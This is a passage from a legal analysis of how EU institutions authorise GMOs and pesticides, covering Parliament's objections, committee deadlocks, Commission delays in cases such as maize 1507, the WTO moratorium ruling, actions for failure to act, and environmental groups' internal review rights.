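The soybean vote was the 31st objection to a GMO since the parliamentary term began in 2024, according to Votemap's *Objection to the renewal of the authorisation for GM soya MON 87769*. Votemap compiles roll-call votes and writes its summaries with AI, but its count is consistent with Parliament's own list in the July resolution, which names 24 earlier objections. All 31 passed, with between 373 and 496 votes in favour, and none was binding. Parliament had passed 36 objections in its 2014 to 2019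 term and 38 in the next, for a total of 105 since 2014.

The majorities come from both the left and the right. According to Votemap, the Social Democrats, the Greens, the Left and the groups to the right of the centre-right European People's Party have backed the objections by a majority every time, while most of the People's Party has voted against. The soybean objection would have passed by 293 votes to 170 even without the three groups furthest to the right.

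The 2011 regulation gives Parliament a narrow right of scrutiny. Parliament may tell the Commission that a draft exceeds the powers the law has given it. The Commission must then review the draft and announce whether it will keep, amend or withdraw it. Parliament therefore begins its demands by claiming that the Commission has exceeded its powers, although most of its arguments concern herbicides, biodiversity and fairness to farmers.

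In its *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* on maize T25, the European Commission listed each procedural step and argued that GM food law requires a decision on every application. Since the committees had failed to give an opinion, the decision was the Commission's to take. It said that Parliament's other points were outside the right of scrutiny and that it was "not required to justify the implementing act as regards these points". The Commission used the same sentence in its reply on maize NK603.

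The Commission answered the other points anyway, over about two pages. On residues, it said that EFSA compares the herbicide-sprayed GM crop with conventional varieties, and that separate pesticide rules limit residues in all food, imported or not. This is reasonable but does not fully answer Parliament's point, because EFSA can find a sprayed plant as safe and nutritious as a conventional one without studying the toxicity of every substance into which the plant converts the herbicide. The Commission also admitted that EFSA was still reviewing the residue limits for glufosinate.

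The Commission is more convincing on the narrow legal question. The legislature gave it the power to decide on GM food, so an unwise decision does not automatically exceed its powers. Parliament can formally complain only that the Commission has exceeded those powers, and most of its objections are about something else.

### Why the favourable opinion prevails

The voting rules favour the Commission's draft, whether or not it follows the scientific opinion. If the Commission proposed to refuse a maize that EFSA had found safe, and the member states deadlocked twice, the Commission could adopt the refusal. National officials are also sometimes willing to support an override, as they did by consensus when the Commission refused Dextro Energy's glucose claims.

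On GMOs, however, the Commission drafts decisions in line with EFSA's opinion, partly because following it is much easier than meeting the duty to explain a departure. If the member states then deadlock, the Commission can adopt its draft.

A member state that withholds its support in committee from a GMO that EFSA has found safe does not have to give the public any reasons, let alone reasons at the scientific level of EFSA's opinion. The treaty requires reasons for binding acts, and a committee vote is only a step towards one. A government that votes against or abstains therefore does not have to say whether it doubts EFSA's toxicology, dislikes the herbicide or is worried about its voters' reaction. The public register must give the result of the vote, but the regulation does not require a breakdown by country, and the minutes record a state's position only if the state asks.

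This is partly defensible. National authorities can put scientific questions to EFSA while it is assessing the product, and the European Commission says that EFSA considered all of those on maize T25. By the time of the vote, the remaining disagreement may well be political. A duty to meet the Pfizer test would also favour governments with large scientific services, and the rest would probably follow EFSA. But a government could explain its vote publicly in a few sentences without needing a toxicologist, and this would show whether it disputes the evidence or simply does not want the product.

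The lack of reasons also weakens the opponents' position. Parliament has argued that the Commission can refuse a GMO that lacks a qualified majority without a change in the law (European Commission, 2023). The Commission usually answers that it has to take a decision. Both can be right, because a refusal is also a decision. But the Commission would have to draft the refusal, explain why it differed from EFSA and submit it to the same committees.

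The opposition of fifteen governments would be a poor explanation for a refusal, since it doesn't identify any problem with the maize. But GM food law, unlike the rules in *Lilly*, allows for other legitimate factors, so a refusal based on the damage that glufosinate does where the crop is grown would have a better chance, particularly if it cited evidence. Governments that want a refusal could supply that evidence, but if they abstain without explanation, they give the Commission nothing to put in the statement of reasons.

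### Who takes the blame

The Commission has long complained that governments leave unpopular decisions to it and then let it take the blame. Jean-Claude Juncker, its president from 2014 to 2019, called the system undemocratic. When the Commission proposed a reform in 2017, it said that no draft decision to authorise a GMO had ever won a qualified majority for or against. Inf'OGM, which opposes GMOs, said that when the states disagree, there is no opinion and the Commission has to decide, usually in favour.

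The complaint is justified for states that ban GM crops at home. After a committee vote in January 2017 on three GM maize varieties for cultivation, Greens/EFA's *GMO cultivation* accused Germany of abstaining and Italy of voting in favour although both banned GM maize on their own territory. In a report on the appeal vote, the German broadcaster DW quoted a Green member of the German parliament calling his government's repeated abstention "passing the buck".

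Agence Europe's *European Parliament opposes import of pesticide tolerant transgenic maize into EU* reports that when MEPs objected to Syngenta's MIR162 maize, they criticised the Commission for authorising imports despite Parliament's objections and the "negative vote of a majority of Member States". According to Achterberg, nine to eleven states supported the five GM crops Parliament was debating in December 2020, and support had been falling for years.

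Both sides describe the votes selectively. Opponents often outnumber supporters, but they rarely represent most of the EU's population. In the 2020 vote, the abstaining states formed the largest group by population. The Commission also has more discretion than it suggests. Under the law in force since 2011, it "may" approve a product after a deadlock but doesn't have to, and the preamble asks it to avoid overriding a predominant position where possible. Sixteen states against eleven looks like a predominant position, at least by number of countries, and the Commission approved that maize anyway. It could have amended the draft, for example by shortening the authorisation, and tried again.

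The deadlock over the January 2024 approvals gave the Commission "a legal obligation to take a decision", as Camille-Cerise Gessant wrote in Agence Europe (*Commission authorises new maize and renews authorisation for two GM oilseed rape*), but the Commission could choose what to decide. It has shown this with crops for cultivation, where it has left drafts unadopted for years, including one for maize 1507.

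### Changing the draft between votes

If the Commission changes its draft, or the evidence behind it, it may have to consult the member states again. The General Court decided this in *Hungary v Commission* (T-240/10), a case about the Amflora potato, which the German company BASF had modified to produce a starch useful for making paper. The potato also carried a gene that makes bacteria resistant to certain antibiotics, which raised a concern similar to the one about virginiamycin.

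EFSA gave a favourable opinion on the Amflora potato in 2005. The member states' committees and then the Council failed to reach a majority for or against authorisation. Under the old rules the Commission could have adopted its drafts, but it had doubts about the resistance gene and asked EFSA for a further opinion. In June 2009 EFSA again found Amflora unlikely to cause harm, although two of its scientists dissented. In March 2010 the Commission authorised the potato on the basis of the new opinion, without consulting the committees again.

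Hungary sued, and in December 2013 the General Court annulled the authorisations. Their operative terms matched the drafts the states had seen, but the scientific basis had changed. The court held that the Commission should have submitted the amended drafts to the committees. Because the earlier votes had been so divided and the new opinion contained dissents, another vote might have ended differently. BASF had already withdrawn Amflora from the European market in 2012.

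The states therefore vote on the reasons as well as the result. An official who obtains a new opinion after a deadlock, perhaps to strengthen an override, should assume that the draft needs another vote. The rule had the awkward effect of penalising the Commission for asking EFSA a further question when it could have authorised Amflora on the old opinion. It is still the better rule, because the states could hardly judge a safety decision without seeing the assessment it relied on.

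Changing a draft to win votes creates a different problem. The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (First Chamber)* (2013) describes how the Commission did this with flusilazole, a fungicide made by DuPont. Ireland, which carried out the first assessment, recommended approval for ten years. EU scientists later said that the fish studies could not rule out effects on reproduction, so DuPont supplied a study covering the whole life cycle of a fish. In October 2003 technical experts concluded that the results fully addressed the states' concerns.

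Several states were not satisfied because they suspected that the fungicide flusilazole interfered with hormones. In July 2004 the Commission drafted a ten-year approval with no limit on crops, which eight states said they could not support. In April 2005 it offered seven years, and by the end of that year it had also restricted use to maize, oilseed rape, sugar beet and cereals other than rice. The committee deadlocked on that version in March 2006, and so did the Council. In September the Commission cut the period to 18 months. This version also failed to win a qualified majority, but the Council did not oppose it, and the Commission adopted it in December 2006. Without a decision by the end of that month, flusilazole would have had to leave the market.

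The court mentions no new study between the seven-year draft and the 18-month one. The Commission justified its earlier restrictions by the hazards of flusilazole and the remaining uncertainty about hormones. These may be good reasons for caution, but they do not explain why 18 months was right when seven years had been acceptable in June. The Commission cut the period after several states had continued to express concerns.

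DuPont asked the court to annul only the time limit and the restriction to four crops, because annulling the whole measure would have removed flusilazole from the list of approved substances. The court found the request inadmissible because the restrictions were an essential part of the approval, and removing them would have left a different measure from the one the Commission had adopted. A company that gets a restricted approval can therefore be unable to challenge the restrictions without risking the approval itself. DuPont did benefit from the delay, because the court's president had suspended the restrictions in July 2007 until the judgment, which came almost six years later.

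### The 2015 opt-out

The EU has tried to ease the deadlock with Directive 2015/412, which allows a member state to stop a GM crop from being grown on its territory even if the EU has authorised it. During the authorisation procedure, the state can ask the company to exclude its territory from the application. If the company refuses, or the crop is already authorised, the state can pass its own ban on grounds such as land use, agricultural policy or the economic effect on farmers. These grounds must not conflict with the EU's environmental risk assessment, so a state cannot use them to dispute the assessment's scientific findings.

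DW reported that seventeen countries used the opt-out and two more used it for part of their territory. Most never had to justify opting out, because Monsanto, which owned the only GM maize then grown in the EU, did not object.

A state that bans a crop on safety grounds has a much harder task. Italy had banned the same maize in 2013 as an emergency measure and prosecuted farmers who planted it, among them Giorgio Fidenato. In *Fidenato* (C-111/16), the Court of Justice held in 2017 that a state can take such measures only if a serious risk to health or the environment is evident, and that the precautionary principle does not relax this condition. Governments that use the opt-out avoid this burden because they do not have to claim that the crop is dangerous.

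The 2017 cultivation votes suggest that few governments stopped obstructing GM crops for others once they could ban them at home, though the Commission might have hoped they would. Inf'OGM found that Germany, the Netherlands and Croatia either abstained or voted in favour, although they restricted GM crops at home. France switched from its usual abstention to a vote against. In the Appeal Committee that March, 14 of the 28 states voted against renewing the authorisation of Monsanto's MON810 maize, according to Inf'OGM, and 16 voted against two new varieties. The committee delivered no opinion in any of the three votes.

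### Two failed reforms

In April 2015 the Commission proposed a similar opt-out for imported GM food and feed. Parliament's environment committee voted against it that October, as Eco-Business' *EU votes down countries’ proposal to opt out of GM imports* reported, and the full Parliament then rejected it. Many MEPs thought national import bans could not work in a single market without border controls. They also wanted a change in how the EU authorises GMOs, which the proposal did not offer. According to Achterberg, the long series of objections began as a result two months later.

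In February 2017 the Commission proposed changing the voting rules in the Appeal Committee. Abstentions would no longer count, ministers could meet for a further vote, and each country's vote would be public. The Commission could also ask the Council for a non-binding opinion.

Leaving abstentions out of the count would have made less difference than the Commission's complaints about them imply. In the 2017 vote that Inf'OGM recorded, removing Germany leaves 15 of 27 states against the draft, just over 55%, but they had only about 54% of the remaining population. In the 2020 maize vote, removing the four abstaining states leaves 14 of 23 against, with about 56% of the population. Both fall short of the required 65% of the population, so both votes would still have ended in no opinion. Publishing the votes would probably have had more effect, because governments would have had to defend their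 abstentions at home, although the proposal did not require them to explain their votes.

The Council and Parliament never adopted the proposal. On 16 July 2025 the European Commission decided to withdraw it, and it published the withdrawal that October. Parliament still asks for reform in each objection. In its replies, the Commission refers to the proposal, which the legislators left pending for eight years.

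### The 2026 law on new genomic techniques

In 2026 the EU exempted some plants made with new genomic techniques from the GMO authorisation procedure. These techniques, such as gene editing, change a plant's own DNA or add genes from plants it could breed with. The new law divides the resulting plants into two categories. Category 1 plants are very similar to conventional ones and need only a simplified check, while category 2 plants still need a GMO-style authorisation and risk assessment, according to Food Ingredients First's *EU Parliament’s environmental committee backs trilogue deal on New Genomic Techniques*.

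For category 1 plants, the company submits a declaration and the authorities verify that the plant meets the criteria. There is no risk assessment and only the seeds need a label, which critics complain about in Inf'OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NGTs* (2026). Member states cannot ban these plants. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide do not qualify.

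The law passed only because the Council, voting under the same 55% and 65% rules, reached a majority that the committees have never reached for a GMO. The Council of the European Union's *Résultat du vote* (2026) records the vote on 21 April. Eighteen states with 66.59% of the population voted in favour, six voted against, and Germany, Belgium and Bulgaria abstained, according to Inf'OGM. France had long opposed the text but changed its position. It has about 15% of the EU's population and could have blocked the law by abstaining.

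Parliament held its final vote on the law on 17 June. Friends of the Earth Europe called it "a dark day for European citizens" in a statement carried by EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026). Hungarian environmental groups quoted in Mandiner's *Botrányos szavazás Brüsszelben* (2026) said that the amendments and a motion to reject the law failed, so the Council's text passed unchanged. They noted that Hungary's constitution commits the country to farming without GMOs. A Hungarian MEP from the Fidesz party objected that governments would lose the power to keep gene-edited crops out of their fields.

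For category 1 plants, the legislature has made one general decision in place of many individual ones. EFSA will not give a safety opinion on each plant, so the Commission will have no opinion to override and the member states will have no draft decision to deadlock on. Maize such as NK603 × T25 remains under the old rules because it contains genes from bacteria. Friends of the Earth does not expect the new plants to be ready for sale for some years.

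## Blocking an opinion by not deciding

The duty to give reasons applies to decisions. If the Commission receives a favourable opinion and never acts on it, there are no reasons to compare with the opinion. Meanwhile, a product that needs approval stays off the market, just as if the Commission had refused it. A product already on sale stays on sale while the Commission delays. Cypermethrin remained approved for more than three years between EFSA's findings of high risk and the Commission's decision.

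### Maize 1507 and the repeated opinions

*Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2013) describes the early history of maize 1507, which produces a protein that kills certain insects and also tolerates the weedkiller glufosinate. In July 2001 the American company Pioneer Hi-Bred applied through Spain to sell it for cultivation. The Spanish authority found no scientific evidence of a risk to health or the environment. Other member states objected, so the Commission asked EFSA, which reached the same conclusion in January 2005.

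The GMO directive allows 120 days for a decision when states maintain their objections, excluding up to 90 days spent waiting for EFSA. In July 2006 the Commission asked EFSA for a second opinion, and in November EFSA confirmed its first opinion. Even if the 120 days started only then, as the Commission later argued, they ran out on 17 March 2007.

That year the environment commissioner, Stavros Dimas, proposed openly overriding EFSA's opinions. Inf'OGM reported that he wanted to refuse both 1507 and another insect-resistant maize, Bt11, and that the industry association EuropaBio accused him of relying on studies published after the deadline for a proposal. To refuse, the Commission would have had to explain why those studies outweighed EFSA's opinions, but it never adopted a refusal. In July 2008 it asked EFSA for a third opinion, and EFSA again confirmed its conclusions.

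By 2015 EFSA had updated its original opinion six times, according to the European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament resolution of 6 October 2016*. The Commission said it had wanted the updates to address member states' concerns or review new evidence. It used EFSA's later opinions, on butterflies and moths that might eat the maize's pollen, to propose a distance of 20 metres between the maize and protected habitats. But EFSA never withdrew its view that the maize was unlikely to cause harm if growers took suitable precautions, and the Commission could have written those precautions into an approval at any time.

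### Calling on an institution to act

Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a company to sue an institution for failing to act. The company must first call on the institution to take a particular step. The institution has two months to define its position, and if it does not, the company has another two months to sue. A refusal counts as a position, so a company that receives one must instead seek annulment of the refusal. A letter saying that the institution is still considering the matter does not count as a position.

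Pioneer used this procedure twice. Its first call to act reached the Commission in January 2007. The Commission replied that it was studying the file and finalising a draft, and Pioneer sued in May. Twenty months into the case, the Commission sent a draft to the member states' committee. The court then closed the case without a ruling, because Pioneer had obtained the step it had asked for.

The committee deadlocked on 25 February 2009. Under the old rules the Commission then had to send its proposal to the Council "without delay", but it did not. The Commission received Pioneer's second call to act on 29 December 2009 and answered that the incoming commissioners would decide. Pioneer sued on 13 April 2010, and the judgment came in September 2013.

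### The Commission's explanations

The Commission first argued that Pioneer could not sue over a proposal to the Council, since a proposal is only a preparatory step. The EU General Court disagreed because nobody could adopt a final decision until the Commission had sent the proposal. Without a right to sue at that stage, Pioneer would have had no way to challenge the Commission if it blocked the application indefinitely.

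The Commission then said it had needed time to consider its options because so many states had opposed the draft or abstained. The court noted that the Commission had not explained what those options were. The Commission also could not hold the proposal back on the ground that ministers might reject it. Under the voting rules, a further deadlock would have required the Commission to adopt the proposal itself.

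The wait for new commissioners did not excuse the delay either. The outgoing commissioners had more than eight months after the vote before they were limited to handling current business, and the new ones took office on 10 February 2010, before the two months expired on 1 March. The Commission also argued that a proposal might prejudge a coming debate on GM crops in general, but it had approved the Amflora potato, a GM crop, on 2 March 2010.

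In June 2010, after Pioneer had sued, the Commission asked EFSA for another opinion, and it later relied on the result to justify the delay. The court replied that new information about GMOs will always appear, and that the Commission cannot "in a dilatory manner, repeatedly request opinions from EFSA". This is useful to anyone facing a silent override, but the court did not say how many requests are too many. It relied mainly on the fact that the Commission had asked EFSA nothing between the committee's vote and Pioneer's call to act, and by 1 March 2010 had raised no scientific doubt that could explain the delay.

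### The Council vote and the second start

The Commission sent the proposal to the Council on 6 November 2013. It decided to authorise the maize if ministers reached no decision, according to Agence Europe's *Commission places MON 1507 maize issue before Council* (2013). When ministers voted on 11 February 2014, nineteen countries opposed the maize, five supported it (Spain, Estonia, Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom) and four abstained (Germany, Belgium, Portugal and the Czech Republic).

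The opponents had 210 weighted votes and needed 260 to reject the proposal. Germany had 29 votes and each of the other abstaining countries had 12, so Germany and any two of them could have stopped the maize by voting against it.

Agence Europe's *Despite overwhelming political opposition of Council, TC 1507 will be cultivated* (2014) reports that Tonio Borg, the health commissioner, said the Commission had to authorise TC 1507 maize. Hungary read out a 1999 declaration in which the Commission promised to avoid opposing a predominant position in the Council on sensitive matters. Borg replied that the declaration was not binding and applied only before a Council vote. The Council's legal service said that the Commission could amend or withdraw the proposal until the Council acted.

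The Commission did not authorise the maize after all. Agence Europe reported that Greenpeace saw the same fault in the 1507 proposal as in the Amflora authorisations, because national officials had not voted again after EFSA's further opinion. In July 2016, almost two and a half years after the ministers' vote, the Commission restarted the procedure, citing new scientific information and the Amflora ruling. The repeated opinions therefore delayed Pioneer twice, because the Commission used them first to put off a draft and later to explain why the draft had to go back to the committee.

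The Standing Committee deadlocked in January 2017 and the Appeal Committee in March. A member of the European Parliament then asked the Commission whether it would permanently ban the maize. In its answer of 14 July 2017, which Réseau Semences Paysannes (2017) reproduces, the Commission pointed to EFSA's several positive opinions and said that in such cases it was "obliged to adopt a decision" even without a majority of states behind it. Meunier (2024) reports in *Through its silence, the European Commission has been keeping Mon810 maize authorised* that more than seven years later the Commission had still not adopted one. It does not appear to have done so since.

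The company, now called Corteva, could presumably sue again. Inf'OGM suggests that seed companies hesitate because the Commission might respond to pressure by refusing approval, citing risks that EFSA had identified, before the company could discuss them. Approval would also be worth less now, because most member states had used the 2015 opt-out against the maize by January 2017, according to CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* (2017).

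### The moratorium and the WTO panel

Pioneer had applied during a wider moratorium. The EU approved no new GMOs between October 1998 and May 2004, when the Commission authorised imports of Bt11 sweet corn. No law imposed the moratorium. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling GMOs and tracing them through the food chain. The old voting rules allowed the Commission to adopt draft approvals despite a deadlock, but it generally held them back.

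The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The EU denied that there was a moratorium and said it was considering each application on its merits. In 2006 the WTO panel found that a general moratorium had existed from June 1999 until at least August 2003. It relied on the absence of approvals and on what governments and EU officials had said at the time. An explanation that is plausible for one late application is much less plausible if every other application is late too, so it is useful to look at many files together.

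The panel found that the EU had breached a WTO rule requiring countries to complete their approval procedures without "undue delay". It reached the same conclusion on 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined. It did not accept that the EU could wait for better legislation, or that scientific uncertainty in itself justified delaying a decision. An uncertain authority can refuse an application, approve it with conditions or take a provisional measure.

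The panel did not require the EU to justify the moratorium scientifically. WTO rules require health measures to rest on a risk assessment, but the panel treated the moratorium as a way of running the approval procedure, not as a health measure, and so judged it only under the rule on delay. It did apply the risk assessment rule to bans that six member states had imposed on approved GMOs, and it found against all of them.

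The moratorium had ended by the time of the ruling, so the panel made no recommendation about it. It did ask the EU to correct the delays in applications still pending. A WTO ruling cannot approve a maize. Only a government can bring a complaint, so a company needs one willing to take up its case.

### Pharos and the salmon hormone

The Commission's delay was easier to defend in a case about somatosalm, a hormone that helps salmon adapt when they move from fresh water to the sea. In 1994 the Belgian company Pharos applied for a listing that would exempt the hormone from residue limits in food. The EU's committee on veterinary medicines recommended the listing, but national officials removed somatosalm from one draft in 1995, and a second draft failed to win a qualified majority that October. Four states opposed it and six abstained. The opponents feared that listing somatosalm would undermine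 the moratorium on the related hormone for dairy cows. That moratorium later caused the Commission to lose the *Lilly* case.

Pharos called on the Commission to act in March 1996. In April the Commission asked the veterinary committee whether farmers might misuse the hormone to make fish grow faster. The committee answered in June that this risk did not exist, and in September the Commission sent the Council a proposal to list the hormone. Pharos had already sued, but the court no longer needed to rule on the failure to act, and it rejected the claim for damages.

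Pharos appealed on the damages, arguing that eleven months could not be "without delay". The European Court of Justice rejected the appeal in *Pharos SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1999). It held that the phrase requires the Commission to move quickly but sets no exact period. The Commission was free to change its proposal after the deadlock, so it needed time to consider what to change. In a highly complex and sensitive case, it could also ask for another opinion, even though the regulation did not mention one.

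Pharos and Pioneer received different rulings partly because the rules on residues, which applied to Pharos, set no overall deadline for a decision. The Commission also acted differently in the two cases. In Pharos's case, it asked the veterinary committee a specific question that national officials had first raised in their own committee, and it proposed the listing within three months of the answer. In Pioneer's case, it asked EFSA nothing about maize 1507 for more than a year after the deadlock.

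### Progesterone and the claim for damages

CEVA, a French company, applied in 1993 to have the hormone progesterone listed for use in cattle and horses. In October 1996, the veterinary committee recommended listing it without a residue limit. The Commission sent the committee new data and stopped the adoption procedure. The delay became costly because the law prohibited using any unlisted substance in food-producing animals from 1 January 2000. The committee confirmed its opinion in December 1999, but the Commission did not propose a listing until 25 July 2001.

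CEVA and Pfizer sued for failure to act and for damages. The Court of First Instance held the EU liable for the 19 months of inaction after the ban took effect. It found that, even if the science was complicated, the Commission should have protected the companies in the meantime, for example by setting a provisional limit or postponing the ban. The court gave the parties six months to agree on the amount of damages.

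The Court of Justice overturned the lower court's ruling in 2005 and dismissed the claims. A claimant must show that the institution broke a rule meant to give individuals rights, that the breach was sufficiently serious, and that it directly caused the loss. If the institution had a choice about what to do, a breach is serious enough only if the institution "manifestly and gravely" exceeded the limits of that choice. If it had little or no choice, breaking the rule may be enough. The lower court had not established how much choice the Commission had, or why the Commission should have followed the veterinary committee when other scientific bodies disagreed.

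The Court of Justice judged the case itself and found that the Commission had wide discretion. It was reasonable for the Commission to wait until May 2000 for a second EU scientific committee to review its findings, since that committee had contradicted the first. The Commission then decided that the hormone should have a residue limit, which took time to work out. It could not set a provisional limit, because the law allowed one only if there was no reason to suspect a hazard.

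The ruling is sensible on its facts, because two expert bodies disagreed. It also shows why damages for delay are so rare. Institutions tend to delay controversial cases, and the courts allow them the most discretion in those cases. A company seeking compensation must also prove causation, by showing that a prompt decision would have been favourable and would have led to sales.

Pioneer might have had a stronger argument than CEVA that the breach was serious, because its case involved a statutory deadline and a duty to send the proposal on. But it would have struggled to prove its losses, because in 2009 nobody could say whether ministers would have rejected the maize or how many farmers would have bought the seed.

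### What a successful action forces

| Product and call to act | The Commission's next formal step | Ruling on the failure to act |
|---|---|---|
| Somatosalm, March 1996 | Proposal to the Council, September 1996 | None needed, because the Commission had acted |
| Progesterone, July 2000 | Proposal for a listing, July 2001 | None needed, because the Commission had acted |
| Maize 1507, January 2007 | Draft to the member states' committee, January 2009 | None needed, because the Commission had acted |
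| Maize 1507, December 2009 | Proposal to the Council, November 2013, after the judgment | Failure to act, September 2013 |

In three of the four cases the Commission acted before the court could rule, so the threat of a judgment may be more effective than a judgment itself. But the Commission can end the case by taking the smallest step that satisfies the call to act, and if it does not then take the next step, the company has to start again.

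If the action succeeds, the court declares that the institution has failed to act. Under Article 266 of the treaty, the institution must then do what is necessary to comply. For maize 1507, this meant submitting a proposal to the Council, according to EUbusiness. The court cannot take the decision itself or tell the institution which decision to take. A refusal would also end the failure to act, but it would have to include reasons. Those written reasons may be the main benefit of the action for a company facing a silent override, because the company can challenge them and compare them with the opinion.

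### How to recognise a silent override

A slow decision is not necessarily an override. The simplest check is to list the dates of the opinions, requests to the agency and votes, and see what the institution was waiting for between them. If it was waiting for an answer that could change the outcome, as in the salmon case, it probably delayed in good faith. If it had asked no question, or one the agency had already answered, the delay needs another explanation.

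Explanations for a delay that are unrelated to the product, such as the arrival of new commissioners or a reform of the law, are a bad sign. So is faster treatment of similar products. Meunier notes that in 2024 the Commission renewed the authorisation to import MON810 maize less than six months after a favourable opinion. EFSA had also given a favourable opinion on growing MON810 in the EU in June 2009, but the Commission had still not decided on that renewal. When Inf'OGM asked why, the Commission replied that it "reflects on the way forward" and later that it could share no further information.

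Farmers can still grow MON810 where states have not banned it, because the old authorisation continues until the Commission decides. 1507 has no such authorisation, so growing it stays illegal while the Commission delays. An institution is more likely to be avoiding a decision if the delay produces an outcome it would find awkward to defend in writing.

### Drafting against silence

The contrast between Pharos and Pioneer shows that a fixed deadline is better than "without delay". Every stage should have one, including the Commission's final decision. According to Meunier, the Commission has no legal deadline for deciding on MON810 now that the member states have voted. The EU Charter still entitles people to have their affairs handled within a reasonable time, but a company would have to argue in court about what is reasonable.

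Deadlines did not produce a decision on maize 1507, so the law also has to specify what happens when an institution misses a deadline. If the opinion took effect automatically, institutions could no longer block it by not deciding, but scientists would make the final decision whenever politicians were slow. That is hard to reconcile with the court's view in *Pfizer* that scientists lack political responsibility.

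A duty to explain the delay is a milder remedy. The Court of Justice came close to one in the progesterone case, where it said that because the law set a date for the ban, the absence of a decision by then "must be justified". But it accepted a justification that the Commission set out largely in its defence. The duty would be more useful if the institution had to publish its explanation while the delay was still going on. A legislator could write:

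> If the Commission has not adopted a decision within six months of receiving the opinion, it shall publish a statement within 14 days. The statement shall identify any finding in the opinion that the Commission disputes, the information it still needs, who will supply it, and the date by which it will decide. If the Commission has not decided by that date, it shall be deemed to have refused the application.

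EFSA gave its third opinion on maize 1507 in October 2008, so the Commission would have had to publish a statement by May 2009 admitting that it disputed none of EFSA's findings and was waiting for no information. The deemed refusal would also have helped Pioneer. It would have contained no reasons, so Pioneer could have asked a court to annul it on that ground instead of asking for a declaration that the Commission had failed to act. EU law already treats a request for documents as refused if the institution does not answer in time.

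The clause would need a different last sentence for products already on sale. If the approval lapsed, a manufacturer with a favourable opinion would lose its market because the Commission was late, which is why GM food law extends the old authorisation. The clause could instead let the approval lapse only if the agency's opinion was negative. MON810 would then have remained legal, but the Commission would have had to give reasons by a fixed date to keep cypermethrin on the market after EFSA's findings.

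## Challenging an override in court, and what it costs the institution

An applicant can challenge a decision in court once an institution has adopted it, but must bring the action for annulment within two months under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The period runs from the day the institution notified the applicant or, for a published regulation, from fourteen days after publication. The court's rules add ten days for distance. Pfizer sued within weeks of the Council's ban.

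### Who may sue directly

A member state can challenge a decision without showing that the decision harms it. France did so over the scrapie rules, and Hungary over the Amflora potato.

A company may sue over a decision addressed to it, such as a refusal of its own application. Otherwise it must usually show that the decision concerns it directly and individually. A decision concerns a company directly if it changes the company's legal position and leaves no one a real choice about how to apply it. Individual concern is much harder to show. Under the *Plaumann* judgment of 1963, the decision must affect the company because of something that sets it apart from everyone else, almost as if the decision were addressed to it. Pfizer could argue this about virginiamycin because nobody else made it. Alpharma was the only manufacturer of bacitracin zinc in the European Economic Area, as Segnana notes.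 A farmer who fed either antibiotic to pigs was one of thousands and would probably have failed the test.

Since 2009 the treaty has required a company to show only direct concern when it challenges a general rule that is not legislation and needs no implementing measures. This helps a firm when a product ban also affects all its competitors.

Neither route is much use to people who object to an approval. Cypermethrin may kill a beekeeper's bees, but the law does not single the beekeeper out. PAN Europe's *First ever case against pesticide permit in highest EU Court* complains that industry always had access to the EU courts while citizens' organisations did not. For years the group had to work through national courts, asking judges to refer questions to the Court of Justice. In January 2023 it won a ruling this way against the misuse of derogations for banned pesticides. But a referral requires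 a suitable national dispute and a judge willing to make it.

### Internal review for environmental groups

The Aarhus Convention, a treaty signed in 1998, gives the public a right to challenge breaches of environmental law. The EU applied it to its own institutions through Regulation 1367/2006, which lets an environmental group ask an institution to review its own act. If the institution refuses, its reply is a decision addressed to the group, which the group can challenge in court.

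At first the regulation covered only acts of individual scope. An authorisation of a GM maize counted because it names the company that holds it, but the approval of a pesticide substance did not, because it is a general rule. PAN Europe won a case against this limit in the General Court, then lost it on appeal in 2015. After environmental groups complained to the committee that monitors the convention, the EU widened the regulation to cover general rules that are not legislation. The new rules on access to justice took effect on 28 October 2021, according to EU Monitor, less than a month before the Commission renewed cypermethrin.

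An environmental group may ask for a review if it is independent, non-profit and at least two years old, and has environmental protection as its main aim. Since 29 April 2023, other members of the public may also ask for one, through a group or a lawyer. They must show that the breach impairs their own rights more than other people's, or gather 4,000 supporters from at least five member states.

The group has eight weeks to make its request, and the institution must act within 22 weeks after that period ends. In the cypermethrin case, PAN Europe sent its request on 20 January 2022, 57 days after the Commission adopted the renewal. This was in time because the eight weeks can run from publication. The Commission refused on 23 June, exactly 22 weeks after the request. A group that wants to stop an approval can therefore expect to wait about seven months before it can go to court.

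The request largely fixes what the group can argue later. According to European Law Blog, the request must raise plausible (meaning substantial) doubts about the institution's assessment, and the court will not consider new grounds or evidence afterwards. The group can develop an argument only if it is closely linked to one already in the request. Antidote Europe challenged the renewal of glyphosate's approval, relying on a finding by the World Health Organization's cancer agency that the weedkiller is probably carcinogenic. The Commission answered that EFSA and ECHA had concluded otherwise, and the General Court dismissed the action.

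In effect, a group that disagrees with EFSA has to meet something like the Pfizer test, within eight weeks and without an agency's staff. It has to explain why the cancer agency's reading of the studies is better than EFSA's, not just cite the cancer agency's conclusion. PAN Europe had an easier task with cypermethrin because it could quote EFSA against the Commission.

De Lucia argues in *The New Aarhus Regulation and the Defensive Behaviour of the European Legislator* that the 2021 reform corrected the limits on who may request a review and which acts they may challenge, but not the unfairness of the procedure. An institution still judges its own act first. But the procedure matters because it forces the Commission to answer specific objections in writing, and the cypermethrin judgment dealt with the weaknesses of those answers.

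Groups also request internal review of decisions that are not overrides. Up to entry 58, the register on the European Commission's *Requests for internal review* page includes eight requests about pesticides, ten about GMOs and two about authorisations of hazardous chemicals. One of the GMO requests concerns the 2015 authorisation of maize NK603 × T25. In the GMO cases, the groups generally objected to decisions that agreed with EFSA.

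### An attack on the substance or on the explanation

Article 263 lists four grounds for annulment: lack of competence, breach of an essential procedural requirement, breach of the treaties or of a rule that applies them, and misuse of powers. A failure to state reasons breaches an essential procedural requirement. An institution that makes a manifest error of assessment breaches the law it was supposed to apply, because it has applied that law to facts that the evidence does not support.

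Suppose the Commission refused Lumarin, the invented ham additive in the model statement of reasons, without explaining why the new survey of children's diets outweighed EFSA's. The applicant could win even if the new survey was excellent, because nobody could follow the Commission's reasoning. If the Commission had explained itself clearly but the survey covered only adults, its conclusion about children would be a manifest error because it would not follow from the evidence.

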